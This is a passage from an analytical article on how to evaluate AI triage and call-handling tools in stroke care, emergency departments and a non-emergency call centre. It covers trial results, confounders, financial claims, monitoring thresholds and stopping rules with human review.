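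The effect on patients is much less certain. The odds of living independently after 90 days were 1.3 times as high with the software, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.42 to 4.0 times. SWIFT-EVT estimates that each hour saved multiplies those odds by 1.25, so saving 11 minutes would raise them by about 4 per cent. Detecting so small a change would take roughly 40,000 patients in each group. A trial as small as this one can test whether the AI saves time, but the effect on outcomes has to be estimated from a published curve relating time to outcomes.

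The same reasoning casts doubt on the trial's most striking result, a fall in deaths from 31 to 13 per cent, which eleven minutes can't plausibly explain. The patients treated with the software had slightly healthier brain scans and fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery, and chance may explain the rest. The trial counted only patients who had the surgery, so it doesn't show how many false alerts staff dealt with or whether other patients waited while they did.

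### Before and after in three emergency departments

The cheapest design compares a service before and after it installs the AI. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic model to one such comparison, a clinical study that Taylor and colleagues published in 2025. Three emergency departments in one US health system installed software that estimates each patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or admission. It recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5, but the nurse still decides. The data cover 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after each launch.

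| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits analysed | 81,464 | 89,259 |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Patients rated low urgency (levels 4 and 5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Patients rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Left before staff decided on their care | 2.3% | 2.2% |

The clinical study attributes 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the software after adjusting for other factors. The mechanism is believable because nurses sent more patients with minor problems to fast-track areas. The last row of the table is the total number of visits minus the visits analysed. The economic analysis leaves out those 3,925 people, but this matters less here than it might have because the share who left barely changed.

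The rise in visits is harder to credit to the software. By Little's law, a stay that is 5 per cent shorter makes room for about 5 per cent more patients at the same level of crowding, but visits rose by 9.6 per cent. Using the medians as a rough guide, about 3 per cent more people were in the departments at any moment after the launch. The 180-day periods before and after the launch also fell in opposite halves of the year. At the first site, the "before" period began in November 2020, when the pandemic was probably still keeping some patients away.

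The financial gain comes from those extra visits. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, of which $12.6 million was extra operating margin if most of a hospital's costs are fixed. If every visit costs the same, the extra margin was $0.9 million. With a 5 per cent gain in throughput, the software breaks even at a price of $66.02 a visit under the first assumption and $4.69 under the second. Danaher, whose subsidiary sells the software, funded the analysis, and several of the researchers work for it or receive royalties.

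Comparing AI triage only with the old process credits it with gains that a better paper-based rule might also have delivered. A useful second comparison is with what the service could achieve without buying anything. Medical Economics (2026) reports a 13-week field trial at Mayo Clinic Arizona, with more than 11,000 patients, of a simple rule for deciding where to send people. The rule uses information that triage already collects, and it cut the length of stay by 11 minutes.

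Other changes can invalidate a before-and-after comparison. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation in which the mean time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the hospital introduced AI for chest X-rays. But the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway, and the study included only 68 cancers, so the evaluation could not show what the AI had contributed.

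### Reports from emergency call centres

Emergency call centres have mostly reported a single number, the share of calls that the AI handles. The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon, which Salem's fire department runs, takes about 500,000 emergency and non-emergency calls a year for 32 agencies. The centre answers emergency calls first, and other callers had been on hold for up to 25 minutes. In spring 2026 it began testing a voice assistant called Ava on six non-emergency lines, in a trial due to last until the end of June. Norcross (2026) reported in *Have a non-emergency?* that Ava was handling 60.7 per cent of calls after a month, against a target of 40 per cent.

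As on the advice line, the share of work saved is probably much smaller than the share of calls closed. If the calls Ava closes would have taken a dispatcher two minutes each and the rest take six, closing 60.7 per cent of calls removes 34 per cent of the work. If one in five of the callers whose calls Ava closed rings back and needs four minutes, the saving falls to 20 per cent. The 60.7 per cent may also include callers who hung up.

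The centre would need to publish several other numbers before anyone could judge the effect on the whole service:

- how quickly dispatchers answered emergency calls before and during the trial
- how long non-emergency callers now wait, including the slowest 5 per cent, since "up to 25 minutes" describes only the worst case
- how many callers rang back within a week, on any line
- how many emergencies arrived on the non-emergency lines, and how many of those Ava closed
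- how long a transfer took, given that a caller who wants a person has to say "dispatcher" three times

Comparing the six lines with the centre's other non-emergency lines wouldn't be a reliable test if the same dispatchers answer both, because any time Ava saved would shorten the wait on every line, as on the advice line. Alternating whole weeks with and without Ava would be a better test. The centre would have to trace repeat callers across weeks, but long queues wouldn't carry over from one week to the next because callers hang up after a few minutes.

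### What to monitor

A forecast is easiest to test if, before launch, the service writes down the value it expects for each input and the value at which the benefit disappears. The table lists both for the advice line at an initial load of 0.95. Each limit is the value at which the wait returns to 210 minutes, or at which misses cancel the gain, if everything else goes as forecast.

| Measure | Forecast | Limit |
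|---|---|---|
| New requests per hour, on all channels | 5.7 | 6.03 |
| Share of AI-closed requests that come back | 20% | 32% |
| Adviser minutes per new request, returns included | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Adviser's free time | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| Mean wait for the adviser | 104 minutes | 210 minutes |
| Urgent requests wrongly closed, if each is as bad as 48 hours' delay | 1% | 3.8% |

The wait can be too long even when every input is within its limit. For example, if requests grow by 3 per cent and 26 per cent of closed requests come back, both figures are within their limits, but the wait is 220 minutes. The service should put its measured inputs back into the formula every week or so and compare the result with the wait without the AI.

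Minutes per request and the number of requests give better early warning than the wait itself because they settle much faster. On a line this busy, the queue can take weeks to recover from one bad afternoon, so the average wait may double by chance or stay short for a month while the load gradually rises. The service should still record the 95th percentile of waits for truly urgent requests, the share of people who give up, and errors by load band and caller group.

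### When to stop

Stopping rules should cover sudden failures as well as slow ones. If the line takes 57 requests in a ten-hour day and the AI normally closes 30 per cent of them, it should close about 17. Closing 28 or more would be over three standard deviations above normal, and a sensible rule is to switch the AI off that day and read the requests it closed. This rule takes very little work and would catch an update that made the software close everything. Any closed request from someone in immediate danger should trigger a review the same day, whatever the average miss rate.

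A stopping rule based on the average miss rate needs more data. For example, a service might stop if it finds seven or more misses among its first 300 urgent requests. If the true miss rate is 1 per cent, as forecast, it has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping by mistake. If the rate is 3.8 per cent, it has about a 94 per cent chance of stopping. But if one request in ten is urgent, the service must handle 3,000 requests to see 300 urgent ones, which takes about 526 hours of operation. Staff would also need to check all 900 requests that the AI closed. At five minutes each, that takes 75 hours, while the AI frees only about 30 hours of the adviser's time in the same period. Reading each transcript in one minute would reduce the checking time to 15 hours. A small service may need outside reviewers, or several services could pool their results.

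Testing the results five times as they accumulate, each time at the usual 5 per cent level, gives about a 14 per cent chance of finding a difference that isn't there. In 2024 AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim LungIMPACT results that favoured prioritisation, but in the full data the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. A service can set its review dates in advance and require stronger evidence to declare success early than to pause, because an unnecessary pause lengthens callers' waits for a few days and a missed failure can do much more harm.

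During a pause, the AI should keep sorting requests, but a person should see every one. For the adviser, this is the same as an outage. If the service has already cut the adviser's hours by 6 per cent, the line can't keep up during a pause, which gives managers a strong reason to ignore their own rule. The cut should therefore wait until the last planned review.
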